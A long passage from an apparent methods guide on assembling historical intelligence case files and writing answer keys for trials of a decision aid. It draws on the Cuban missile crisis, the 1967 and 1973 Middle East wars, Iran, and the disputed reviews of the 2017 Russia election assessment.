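The builder next makes a register of everything that might go into the file. For each document, the builder records when the event it describes took place, when someone wrote it down, when the document arrived and who received it. These times can differ by hours or weeks. Film shot over Cuba on 14 October 1962 was no use to an analyst until someone had developed and examined it. Davis gives another example from Bruce's reprint. On 6 October 1973 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, received a CIA assessment that war between Israel and its neighbours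 was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had started. Someone sorting papers by cover date could easily put that assessment and the first news of the fighting in the same file.

If no record survives of when a document arrived, the builder can look for its first mention in a daily summary or a later estimate. If it appears in neither, it is safer to leave the document out or allow the same fixed delay for every report of that type.

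A document can also reach the government without reaching the analysts. According to published accounts cited by Robarge, Helms wrote to Johnson on 2 June 1967 to warn that Israel would probably start a war within days. The letter was for the president's eyes only, so a file meant to show what analysts knew should not include it, even if the cut-off is 3 June.

With a cut-off at the end of 25 May 1967, part of the register for the two items on that war might look like this:

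| Document | Date | In the file? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA paper on Arab and Israeli military capabilities | 23 May | Yes, for the Soviet item only |
| Mossad estimate | 25 May | Yes |
| Reply by the Office of National Estimates | 25 May | For the Sinai item only |
| CIA and DIA paper on military capabilities | 26 May | No |
| Helms's letter to the president | 2 June | No |

The paper of 23 May gives the official view of Israel's military chances, and the reply of 25 May gives the official view of Soviet intervention. The builder leaves each document out of the test item it would answer. Otherwise, participants could copy the official view, and the test would no longer measure only the aid's influence. For the Sinai item, the builder would then need to supply the figures behind the 23 May paper from other papers of the time.

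Then the builder removes everything added to the documents later, such as archivists' subject headings and editors' footnotes explaining what happened next. References can also reveal the outcome. The State Department printed the 1967 papers in a volume called *The Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1967*, so a participant who sees that title knows there was a war. The safest course is to retype each document as its first readers saw it and keep the archive reference in a separate log. Handwritten notes can stay if the builder can date them to before the cut-off.

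Redactions should stay visible. If a censor blacked out three lines, the file should show a three-line gap with a label such as "withheld at release". Otherwise, a participant may assume that the analysts had no information on the point, when they had information that the public still lacks. Gaps that existed at the time need a different label. Later releases of a document sometimes restore missing words, as successive releases of the 2002 Iraq estimate did. The builder may use these words because they were in the original, but must not fill gaps from memoirs.

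A second person should then read the finished file looking only for things that nobody could have known at the cut-off.

### Signals, noise and the builder's choices

The register may list thousands of documents, but participants have only a few hours, so someone has to choose which ones they see. The danger in choosing can be explained with a distinction Roberta Wohlstetter made in her study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. A signal is information that points to what the adversary intends, and noise is the routine, irrelevant or contradictory information around it. She argued that signs of the attack had existed beforehand but that noise obscured their meaning. As Kern and colleagues explain, she meant that the signals were somewhere in the communication system, not that anyone had recognised them.

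Many writers have since assumed that clear signals always precede a failure. Kern and colleagues tested this assumption on the State Department's cables about Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 to 1979. A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so that cables on similar subjects had similar numbers. A second program then looked for cables unlike the others sent within the same 90 days. The researchers ran it with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables it picked out in at least three.

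These odd cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period, whereas a build-up of signals before a failure would have made them more common as the revolution and the invasion approached. One from 1978 concerned a report that Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, was getting arms from Libya. Another, from Afghanistan, concerned dried apricots. By a separate measure, the overall subject matter of the cables shifted more often as the crises approached, but these shifts were not exceptional compared with earlier ones.

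The study can't show that signals were absent, because an odd cable is not necessarily a warning, as the apricot example illustrates, and analysts had sources other than diplomats. But it gives anyone rebuilding a file good reason to expect strange and worrying reports in quiet years too, and to be suspicious of a crisis file in which nearly everything points to the crisis.

A builder who knows the outcome is likely to include too many of the reports that pointed to it. In Fischhoff (1974), *Hindsight*, people who had learned how an event ended changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. Suppose that 400 reports arrived before an attack and 20 of them, or 5 per cent, pointed towards it. The builder has room for 40 reports and includes 15 of the 20 because they now seem important, so they make up 37.5 per cent of the file. Participants then have a much easier job than the original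 analysts did, and any advice to expect the attack will look better supported than it would have at the time.

Sampling by a fixed rule prevents this. The builder might take every tenth report in order of arrival, or all the reports from three days chosen at random, and must write the rule down before reading the documents. However, the sample may miss something essential. A random draw of 40 from those 400 reports would contain two signals on average, but more than one draw in ten would contain none. As a compromise, the builder can include every report that the agency's own daily summaries mentioned before the cut-off and sample the rest. The analysts and editors who chose reports for those summaries did not know the outcome.

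Another remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the documents. That should be feasible for an obscure case, but almost everyone qualified to read the file on Cuba will know how it ended. For Iran, the builder could give the selector bundles of cables from 1974, 1976 and 1978 with the dates removed, and ask for the 40 in each that bear most on whether the ruler will survive the next year. The selector may well recognise Iran and may guess which bundle is the last, but she still has to apply the same standard to all three, and the builder can compare how alarming the resulting files are. If only the 1978 file is alarming, the builder should check whether the bundle itself was different or the selector had guessed which one it was.

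### Where the papers are

The CIA's online reading room is the largest public source of the agency's own records. History Lab, a project at Columbia University, holds a copy in its *Collections* with 935,716 documents and nearly 12.4 million pages. Some became public under a US order that requires agencies to declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless an exemption applies. The computer-generated text of the scanned pages is garbled in places, so a keyword search can miss relevant documents.

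*Foreign Relations of the United States* (*FRUS*), the State Department's official documentary history, runs to more than 450 volumes. It is often the quickest way to find an estimate and the discussion around it, and Robarge cites it for most of the 1967 papers. But its editors knew how each crisis had ended when they chose what to print. A file taken entirely from *FRUS* reflects those choices and may contain too large a share of signals. It is better to use *FRUS* to locate the main papers and then sample a fuller collection for the rest.

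The State Department's cables from 1973 to 1979 make such sampling possible. History Lab's *Database Guide* counts 3,214,293 records in the collection. The collection includes notices for cables that officials withdrew because they were still classified, so a builder can see where some of the gaps are. History Lab also has the complete run of the president's daily intelligence briefings that the CIA released for 1946 to 1977. A builder can use these to check when news first reached the White House, though a short briefing can't replace the reports behind it.

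The National Security Archive, a private research institute at George Washington University, obtains government documents and publishes many of them in collections on particular events, including the Iranian revolution. Its editors introduce the documents with commentary written long after the events. A builder can use the documents but should keep the commentary out of the file. A collection about a famous event also leaves out most of what else was happening that month.

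In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) combined close reading of State Department documents and memoirs with computer analysis of the whole body of cables, including their number and tone. They found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but didn't stress how serious they were until too late. Officials in Washington were distracted by other events. A case file devoted to Iran removes that distraction, because the participant knows which country to watch. Adding reports on other countries would restore some of it, but a file that fully reproduced a week in Washington would take a week to read, so in practice a trial like this tests how people judge a question after someone has pointed it out to them.

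### How selective release skews the file

Governments withhold the most sensitive papers longest, and these often include intercepted messages and reports from well-placed agents. The cables that Kern and colleagues used went no higher than the "Secret" classification, and some were still partly redacted. The collection also left out the State Department's communications with other agencies, so researchers can't tell from it which cables a CIA analyst saw. Poor record-keeping adds more gaps. Kern and colleagues discarded 14,059 of the 45,385 Iranian cables they collected, or 31 per cent, mostly because the cables were duplicates or had missing or unreadable text. For Afghanistan they discarded only 9 per cent.

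A missing document can reverse the conclusion that the evidence supports. Suppose the odds of an attack start out even, and the released reports together raise them to 2 to 1 in favour. The analysts also had an intercept, still secret, that was four times as likely if no attack was coming. Under the rule Zlotnick used, the intercept divides the odds by four, making them 2 to 1 against. A careful participant who sees only the released papers should therefore expect an attack, even though an analyst who had read everything should not have. If the secret document were instead a warning, analysts who had not expected an attack would look more sensible today than they deserve.

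The builder has to write the evidence key from the file that participants read, without relying on the conclusions of analysts who had more evidence. The aid's script must also stay within that file, because wrong advice that is plausible only to someone who has seen a secret intercept will look foolish to participants who haven't.

The released record can also be fuller for failures than for successes. A public inquiry into a failure may force the release of hundreds of pages of raw reporting, while a success from the same year may be represented only by a finished estimate. Participants could then learn that a thick file with many agent reports means the official view was wrong. To prevent this, the builder should match the files in length and mix of documents, even if that means cutting good material from the famous cases.

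## Writing the answer key when verdicts are disputed

Although the documents in a case file come from archives, the answer key is usually based on a later account of what happened. For a famous case, that account is often a post-mortem, which may address a different question from the one in the test item.

### Truth, evidence and blame

Official reviews of an intelligence failure tend to cover three questions together: what was true, what the evidence supported at the time, and who was to blame. "The agencies were wrong about the weapons" could mean that the weapons did not exist, that analysts misread their reports, or that someone should have been fired.

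An outcome key can come only from a finding about what was true. A finding about what the evidence supported can help write an evidence key, as long as the reviewers judged roughly the same documents participants will read.

Blame should not be scored. Participants had no part in the original events, and experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about responsibility. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, describe such a dispute over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 Iraq estimate. Several inquiries blamed mainly the intelligence agencies, while critics such as the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed mainly the policymakers. The test's builder doesn't have to choose between them, because the answer to "Did Iraq have chemical weapons?" is the same whoever was to blame.

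A failed policy is not evidence of a bad estimate either. Riehle quotes Thomas Fingar, a former senior US intelligence official, as saying that Washington recognises only "policy success and intelligence failure". The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia was accurate but had little effect on US decisions, partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union. A test builder who judged that estimate by what the government did might wrongly mark it as a failure.

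### When the two keys disagree

Suppose a case file supports a 70 per cent chance that a country has chemical weapons. A participant reads it and answers that the weapons exist. The aid then gives the opposite answer, but she keeps hers. Inspectors later search the country thoroughly and find nothing.

Under the outcome key the advice was right, so she under-relied on the aid. Under the evidence key the advice went against the file, so she was right to reject it. If she had accepted the advice, both verdicts would have been reversed:

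| Final judgment | Outcome key: no weapons | Evidence key: probably weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps "weapons" | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Changes to "no weapons" | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |

Outsiders can check the outcome key, and it measures whether judgments are correct, which is what an agency ultimately wants. An evidence key depends on the people who write it, and they may share the conventional view. If an aid's advice were based on a detail in the file that everyone else had missed, the evidence key could mark that advice as wrong, and a participant who saw the point and followed the advice would appear to have over-relied on the aid.

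The main argument for the evidence key is that good reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong answer. Tetlock and Mellers, two psychologists who study forecasting, point out in their 2011 article *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that an event given a 90 per cent chance will sometimes fail to happen. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. They also warn of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by how carefully people made it.

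Luck matters less as the number of items grows. Suppose a test has ten unrelated items, each with a file that makes one answer 70 per cent likely. A participant who always gives the likelier answer will get seven right on average, but has about a 15 per cent chance of getting five or fewer. With a hundred such items, the chance of getting half or fewer right is negligible.

This reassurance holds only if the builder chose the cases without regard to how surprising they were. In a set of famous surprises, the outcome will go against the evidence far more than 30 per cent of the time, so the outcome key would consistently penalise careful readers. Adding more such cases will not help.

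One score is enough when both keys give the same answer. When they differ, the builder should state before the trial which key is the main one, then report the results under both. The outcome key is better for a large, balanced set of cases if an agency wants to know whether the aid makes judgments more accurate. The evidence key is better for a small set, or for a study of how well people weigh advice against documents.

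The evidence key must also reflect anything participants know about the aid's record. In the weapons example, the file gives odds of 7 to 3 that the weapons exist. If participants know that the aid is right nine times in ten, whether or not the weapons exist, its advice of "none" is nine times as likely if there are no weapons as if there are. Under Bayes' rule the odds become 7 to 27, or about a 21 per cent chance that the weapons exist, so accepting the advice becomes sound. If the aid is right only six times in ten, the chance falls from 70 to about 61 per cent, and keeping the original answer is still sound.

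That calculation treats the advice as new evidence. Advice based only on the file participants already have adds less, because the same misleading documents may cause both the aid's mistakes and the participants'. The simplest course is to tell participants that the aid used only this file, give them no record of its accuracy, and write the answer key from the file alone.

### Grading how settled an answer is

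Some answers deserve more confidence than others, so each item needs a grade as well as a key.

| Grade | What the builder needs | Example | Use in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by physical evidence or admission | Objects, photographs or records that a stranger could check, or a credible admission by someone who knew | Soviet missiles were in Cuba in October 1962 | Main score |
| Settled by convergent inquiries | At least two competent inquiries, each with its own access to the evidence, that reach the same answer | Russia interfered in the 2016 US election | Main score, then a second calculation without these items |
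| Contested | Competent inquiries or historians who still disagree | Moscow deliberately provoked the 1967 Arab-Israeli war | Separate report, under each possible answer |

The outcome and the evidence need separate grades because the answer key for an item, such as the one on Cuba, can be settled on the outcome but disputed on the evidence.

Admissions need care because a leader may claim afterwards to have intended whatever happened, or deny an intention that would embarrass him. An admission is stronger evidence if it damages the person who makes it, or if records from the time support it. A failure to find something counts as physical evidence only if someone searched properly.

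If a second inquiry merely repeats the first, their agreement is not useful evidence. The builder should check whether the investigators in each inquiry read the original reports and interviewed witnesses themselves.

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Split the question.** If an estimate forecast a coup by the army and the police carried one out, the CIA's reviewers could still count the forecast as "on target". A test needs one item on whether there was a coup and another on who led it.
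2. **Record the sources.** For each source, the builder notes who wrote it, when, what evidence the writers saw, and the exact sentence that answers the item.
3. **Have two people key the item independently.** Neither should have written the aid's advice. For the evidence key they read only the case file, and each gives a percentage with reasons.
4. **Compare the answers before any discussion.** If one person says 65 per cent and the other 75, both support "yes". If one says 40 and the other 60, the item is contested.
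5. **Fix the key and the grade before collecting data.** The builder dates the record and keeps it unchanged during the trial. Otherwise the results could influence which items look contested.

In the yearly US review of intelligence products, two people grade each product separately and then agree on a score, which a third person reviews. An answer key needs a stricter rule, because two people can talk themselves into agreement on a question that is still open. The builder should keep the graders' original answers and use those to decide the grade. A third person can correct a plain mistake, such as a misread date, but should not settle a matter of judgment.

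The people writing the evidence key will often know the outcome, so hindsight may bias their judgments. Tetlock and Mellers report experimental evidence that asking people to explain the opposite outcome can reduce this bias. Before giving a percentage, each person could therefore write a paragraph on how the same file might have preceded a different outcome.

Training should also help. In two experiments, Marcoci and colleagues had people grade analytic reports against the official US standards. After some basic training, graders agreed more with one another, and their grades came closer to those of experts. But the reports dealt with invented problems that included all the information needed to solve them, and real files leave much more room for disagreement. The researchers also left open whether well-reasoned reports are more often correct.

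### Why inquiries reach different verdicts

Reviewers usually start from a particular kind of mistake. Critics accused the agencies of failing to connect scattered warnings after September 2001, and of connecting too much after Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat warns more readily, raises more false alarms, and gets a reputation for crying wolf. It then becomes more cautious about warning until it misses another threat.

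Such changes need not make the agency any more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers imagine two forecasters who are equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones but who fear different mistakes. Put into figures, suppose that there are 100 regimes, half of them unstable:

| Forecaster | Unstable regimes correctly identified | False alarms | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 45 of 50 | 25 | 70 |
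| Warns reluctantly | 25 of 50 | 5 | 70 |

An inquiry would probably praise the first forecaster for vigilance after a surprise collapse, and the second for restraint after a damaging false alarm. But the two are equally accurate overall and are responding to the same evidence.

A builder should therefore record what kind of mistake led to each inquiry. When the members of Israel's Agranat Commission investigated the failure of 1973, they already knew that analysts had missed an attack. The inquiries into Iraq's weapons began from the opposite mistake, a false alarm. If a set of evidence keys takes its standards from both, participants may have to be bold about warning on one item and cautious on another. Asking for a percentage instead of a decision to warn avoids some of this problem, because it separates a participant's estimate of the odds from her view of which mistake would be worse.

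Inquiries also differ in what they must investigate, who their members are, what those members can see and who wants a particular answer. The reviews of one recent US assessment differ in all four ways.

### The reviews of the 2017 Russia assessment

In December 2016 President Obama asked the US intelligence agencies for a full account of Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, prepared the assessment, and the government published an unclassified version on 6 January 2017. The three agencies judged that Russian President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that last judgment, and the NSA had moderate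 confidence.

The fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in April 2020, reports no significant problems with the analysis. The committee considered the different confidence levels justified.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) agrees in part. It calls the overall assessment "defensible" but argues that the "aspired" judgment did not merit high confidence. It describes the NSA's moderate rating as more consistent with official standards, because the judgment relied heavily on one highly classified report.

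Later the same month the government released a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Intelligence Committee. According to Fox News, the committee found that the agencies had no direct information that Putin wanted to help elect Trump. A milder House report from 2018 had approved of the analysis behind most of the judgments on Russia's election activities but faulted the judgments about Putin's strategic intentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No reason to dispute’*.

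**Mandate.** The senators examined the whole assessment, including whether the agencies had done what the president asked. The CIA's reviewers focused particularly on the "aspired" judgment. *Retconning 'Russiagate'* (DiResta, 2025) also stresses this focus on a single sentence. The reviewers still praised much of the remaining work, which cited 173 agency reports and 74 open sources.

The House staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). But they could not search the agencies' raw reporting themselves, and they say about 30 important FBI personnel were not allowed to speak to them. The CIA's reviewers could describe credible reports that the assessment had left out, some of which suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

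Both parties took part in the Senate review. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, and its Republican chairman released it together, according to *Senate Intel Releases New Report on Intel Community Assessment of Russian Interference* (2020), from Warner's office. The House report came from one party's staff, and the House committee's Democrats disputed the claims made when it was released. The CIA reviewed work that its own officers had led, and it did not coordinate the review with the other agencies.

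**Political pressure.** The CIA's reviewers thought that the rush to finish before Trump took office raised questions about the Obama White House's motives. There was political pressure in 2025 too. Trump had called Russian interference "a total hoax", and when his CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released the review, he accused Obama-era officials of manipulating intelligence. The Japan Times reported that he did not mention that the review supported the earlier conclusion. The title of ODNI's press release accompanying the House report, *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), also goes well beyond anything in the CIA review. A builder should take the answer key from the reports and ignore the announcements.

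Publication dates can also mislead. The House report became public in July 2025, but the committee's chairman had ordered it in 2017, and the press release dates it to September 2020. It should not count as a correction of the Senate report just because it was released later.

The dispute over the Steele dossier shows why exact wording matters. The dossier was a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had given to the FBI. The Senate committee found that the agencies had not used it in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment. The CIA's reviewers agreed that it appeared in an annex, with a note that the agencies had not used it to reach their conclusions. But they also found that the main text listed a reference to that annex as the fourth point in support of the "aspired" judgment. The House Intelligence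 Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* nevertheless cites the CIA review as confirmation that the dossier played no role in the conclusions.

These accounts are partly compatible. The CIA's reviewers say the authors first learned of the dossier on 20 December, a day after the agencies had met to agree on the draft. The dossier may therefore have played no part in forming the judgment but still have appeared later as support for it. "Did the assessment use the dossier?" is a poor item because it doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

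A builder who wanted to use this case might grade the possible items as follows:

| Question | Type of key | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Russian government interfere in the election? | Outcome: yes | Settled by convergent inquiries |
| Did Putin want to help Trump win? | Outcome: disputed | Contested |
| Did the evidence of December 2016 merit high confidence that he did? | Evidence: disputed | Contested |
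| Did officials act improperly in preparing the assessment? | None | Not scored |

The item on interference is settled because the Senate committee and special counsel Robert Mueller, in a separate criminal investigation, both concluded that Russia had interfered. A politician's denial makes an item contested only if a competent inquiry supports the denial.

Putin's wishes are harder to establish. Mueller concluded that Russia had acted on Trump's behalf, which supports "yes". The House finding of no direct information would not show that the answer is "no", since people can want things without leaving direct evidence. The CIA reviewers' doubts about high confidence do not amount to a "no" either, because the reviewers were judging how well the agencies had supported their conclusion.

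The item on confidence can't be used in a trial because it depends on the highly classified report, and in particular on one clause that, according to a senior CIA officer, "five people read" in five ways. The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and thought the assessment's reading was the most likely one, but participants could not check this. Confidence also differs from probability. In the assessment, "high confidence" generally meant good information from several sources, so a participant could think that Putin probably favoured Trump and still have only moderate confidence.

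The argument over blame continued into 2026. In April the Justice Department summoned witnesses before a grand jury in an investigation of John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Witnesses subpoenaed to testify before D.C. grand jury in John Brennan investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors were examining whether he had made false statements about how the agencies prepared the assessment. A career prosecutor had left the case after expressing doubts about it. Winter and Goudsward reported for Reuters that a wider investigation of former officials had stalled by mid-November, after senior prosecutors resigned. Prosecutors had not charged anyone, and Brennan denied wrongdoing.

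A trial might make new documents public, though neither a conviction nor an acquittal would show what Putin wanted in 2016. If new documents do come out, the builder should add them to the record of sources and have two people regrade the affected items before the next group of participants begins.

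## Two worked cases: Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973

In September 1962 American analysts watched a large military build-up in Cuba and judged it to be defensive. Israeli analysts made much the same judgment about a build-up in October 1973. A test builder can easily establish that both groups were wrong about what came next, but it is much harder to establish whether the evidence should have led them to a different answer.

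### The reasoning in the Cuba estimate

SNIE 85-3-62, the estimate of 19 September 1962, started from what Moscow wanted in Cuba. Its conclusions, which the CIA has since published, argued that the Soviet Union valued the island mainly for political reasons and was sending arms to deter an American attack on Fidel Castro's government, and that an offensive base might provoke such an attack. The estimate said Moscow "may be tempted" to add light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles if it believed the United States would not respond militarily. It judged medium-range missiles less likely than a submarine base, and both out of keeping with Soviet policy.

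Richard Lehman, a CIA officer, reviewed the agency's performance for its director two months later. The CIA released a relatively complete version of his report, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), at the request of the National Security Archive. The passages it quotes from the body of the estimate show that the drafters took the missile idea seriously. They reasoned that Soviet planners might want such missiles to make up for their small number of long-range missiles at home, and that defying the United States from so close would be worth a good deal politically if they could get away with it. But the drafters thought the Soviets would "almost certainly" expect a dangerous American reaction, and added that Moscow had not put such weapons even in its East European satellites.

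That last point was wrong. Amy Zegart notes in a 2012 Hoover Institution essay that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. A State Department memorandum of January 1961 reported a working group's finding that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have gone there. The drafters seem to have been unaware of this finding or to have disregarded it.

A builder has to decide whether to include that memorandum. It existed well before the cut-off date, but a participant who reads it loses one of the best reasons for expecting Soviet caution. If the file is meant to match what the drafters had, the builder should leave the memorandum out unless someone can show that the drafters received it.

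### What had reached Washington by 19 September

The missiles were probably already in Cuba when the agencies approved the estimate. Lehman concluded that the first large pieces of missile equipment probably came on the ship Omsk, which docked on 7 or 8 September, and that more followed on the Poltava on the 15th. Trucks then took the equipment to San Cristobal by night. An item should therefore be worded as whether missiles will be in Cuba on 19 October, rather than whether the Soviet Union "will send" them.

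People on the island saw the convoys, but their reports had not yet arrived. Agents mostly had to write in secret ink or something like it, which took at least several days, and refugees could report only after reaching an interrogation centre outside Cuba. Analysts also had good reason to distrust the reports that did arrive. Between May and October the CIA's photographic centre checked 138 raw reports about Cuba. Only three described missile activity unrelated to the known anti-aircraft and coastal missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three.

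Estimates of how many reports were true signals vary a good deal. Zegart cites a figure of 3,500 reports from agents and refugees claiming to have seen missiles before the crisis. The president's intelligence advisory board counted 35 that reflected the real deployment, and McCone, the CIA's director, counted eight. Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, and that none of those had come in by 19 September. If a builder drew 40 of the 3,500 at random, the file would contain an average of 0.4 signals by the board's count and about 0.1 by McCone's. An accurate file for 19 September may well contain no true signals.

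One report complicates Kent's account. According to Zegart, a report of 9 September quoted Castro's personal pilot as speaking of "many mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets". The CIA analyst who saw it was looking for sites to photograph from the air, found it too general for that purpose and gave it routine priority. It may not have reached the people writing the estimate until much later.

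Photographs could not have settled the matter either. U-2 spy planes had flown over Cuba on 29 August and 5 September and found anti-aircraft missile sites, but no recognizable sign of longer-range missiles. On 10 September officials met at the White House to plan more flights. A U-2 had recently strayed over Soviet territory, and another had been lost over China two days before the meeting. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over the island, so the planners chose short ones that avoided known anti-aircraft sites. No U-2 photographed San Cristobal again until 14 October.

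*Photo Gap Delayed Discovery* (2005) argues that the photo gap delayed the discovery of the missiles. A hostile review, *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, dismisses it as an intelligence failure "that did not happen". This dispute hardly affects an item with a cut-off of 19 September. Lehman estimated that a camera could have caught missile equipment at San Cristobal no earlier than 17 September, so even a perfect flight programme would have left two days to find the equipment, develop the film and tell the drafters. The gap matters more for an item set in early October.

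### Whether the estimate was reasonable

Kent's defence, written in 1964, rests on this lack of direct evidence, which left his analysts to rely on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and American anger over Cuba seemed impossible to miss, so the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then made what Kent considered a plain mistake. Kent took some comfort in the fact that the Americans reacted as strongly as his office had expected and that Khrushchev had misjudged them.

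He also rejected the alternative of always assuming the worst. An office that did this would never suffer an unpleasant surprise, but its readers would either stop listening or panic. He would not have changed the estimate much even in early October. He wrote that the new reports would at most have justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about the uncertainty. "Highly unlikely" does not appear in the estimate's published conclusions, so he, its chief defender, described the estimate as firmer than those conclusions were.

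Michael Douglas Smith (not the Abbot Smith who tried to count correct judgments in old estimates) examined this defence line by line in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). His main criticism is that the drafters assumed, without stating or testing it, that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Castro. They pictured a Soviet leader who weighed risks much as an American official would. Drawing on later histories, he adds that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion of Cuba. From that point of view, missiles ready to fire before the Americans found them would protect the island.

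Garthoff, a historian who took part in the crisis as a State Department official, reaches a similar conclusion. He blames the failure on a lack of "estimative empathy", arguing that American analysts did not see how much the Soviets wanted the missiles for defence and deterrence.

If this is right, the drafters correctly saw that Moscow wanted to protect Castro but wrongly concluded that missiles would defeat that purpose. Careful analysts could make this mistake, so it would make convincing wrong advice for a trial. Michael Smith's own remedy, structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses, is less convincing, because people with experience as analysts showed no benefit from that technique in the USS Iowa experiment.

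Zegart thinks attention to individual minds has distracted historians from the organizations. The agencies issued four estimates on Cuba or the Caribbean between January and September 1962. All four were reassuring about Soviet bases, even though the last came after a huge increase in arms shipments. She argues that the agencies could repeat the previous estimate with little debate, whereas changing it meant persuading every agency to abandon what it had already agreed. She also points to a rule that CIA analysts must check reports of missile bases with the photographic centre before publishing them. The presidential advisory board found that analysts had misread this as a ban on publishing any such report without photographic proof. A draft CIA review held by the National Security Archive partly supports her. According to the review, a ban on publication had prolonged the scepticism, and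 without it an item on possible missiles might have appeared in late September.

Zegart calls her evidence preliminary. A trial of individual participants could not test her argument, because someone reading a file alone doesn't have to negotiate with other agencies or defend last month's estimate. If she is right, that person might do better than the agencies did without being a better analyst.

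### McCone's dissent

McCone suspected missiles from the start. On 10 August he told a meeting that the Soviet Union might place medium-range missiles in Cuba and justify them by pointing to American missile bases in Italy and Turkey. In September he kept sending cables from the Riviera, where, according to Zegart, he was on his honeymoon. On 10 September he wrote that he could not see why Moscow would build such costly air defences unless to hide something, such as medium-range missiles. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he suggested that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position elsewhere, and that they might take unusual risks to get it.

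McCone was right about the missiles, but one correct hunch does not show that the evidence supported him, or that he had insight rather than a habit of expecting the worst. Zegart describes him as having "a hypothesis in search of evidence", and says that he always seemed to find signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. The reasons he gave in the second cable also differ from those that Garthoff and Michael Smith now think motivated Khrushchev.

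McCone did not accept that he had lacked evidence. Where the same draft review said there had been "no valid reports of an offensive build-up" at the time of the estimate, he underlined the words and put a question mark in the margin. On 31 October he told the president's advisers that the estimate had not fully appraised the reports available, according to notes in *The Aftermath*, a CIA collection of documents from the end of the crisis and after.

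Lehman's view fell between McCone's and Kent's. He agreed with Kent that nobody had evidence of medium-range missiles on their way to Cuba. But he thought the drafters had given too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet soldiers were manning the new sites. They had also missed a recent sign that Moscow was taking bigger risks. That August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, six submarines with Soviet crews had gone on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command.

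The evidence key is therefore still contested. Most critics fault the drafters for sounding too sure or for failing to prompt a search, and either criticism could be right even if missiles were the less likely answer on 19 September. The result of the CIA's own Bayesian replay depended on its starting odds, and the forgotten missiles in East Germany are a reason to start with higher odds of missiles in Cuba.

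Like the official papers of 1967, the estimate and McCone's cables stay out of the file for the item they would answer. The cables also need care in the register, because the State Department's headings for two of them reverse the sender and recipient. *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* contains McCone's own comments on the estimate, since Lehman quotes its words as his. *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19* contains the estimate's conclusions, which Lehman says others had cabled to him.

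### Facts that came out decades later

By contrast, the deployment itself is well established. American photographs showed 33 medium-range missiles on the island. Moscow acknowledged delivering 42 and withdrew them. In November the CIA found this consistent with its own evidence from ships, photographs and observers, though it could not rule out a few more missiles.

The number of Soviet troops took much longer to establish. The September estimate put Soviet military personnel in Cuba at about 4,000. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis* reported Garthoff's finding, from Soviet sources, that there had been 42,000, twice as many as the Kennedy administration had believed. Zegart gives 41,900, ten times the September figure. That comparison may slightly overstate the estimate's error, because ships were still bringing in men and equipment in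 October and the number on 19 September was probably lower. An item on troop numbers should therefore specify a date in late October.

Nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October 1962 and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022). Some were for short-range battlefield weapons, whose launchers US photo analysts spotted on 25 October, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog relates, but American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there too. They learned it from General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet operation and said at a conference in Havana that nine short-range rockets with nuclear warheads had been in Cuba, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The warheads' presence is settled, but historians have remained unsure how many there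 were, how they were meant to be used and who could have ordered their use, according to the National Security Archive.

Someone writing the answer key in 1963 would have had to leave the warhead item blank and would probably have got the troop item wrong. Answer keys for cases from the 1990s, where much of the other side's archive is still closed, may have similar mistakes.

| Question | Cut-off date | Evidence available | Outcome key | Evidence key |
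|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Soviet medium-range missiles be in Cuba on 19 October? | 19 September | Rapid arms shipments; anti-aircraft sites; no photograph of such missiles; Soviet caution in earlier crises | Yes; settled | Contested |
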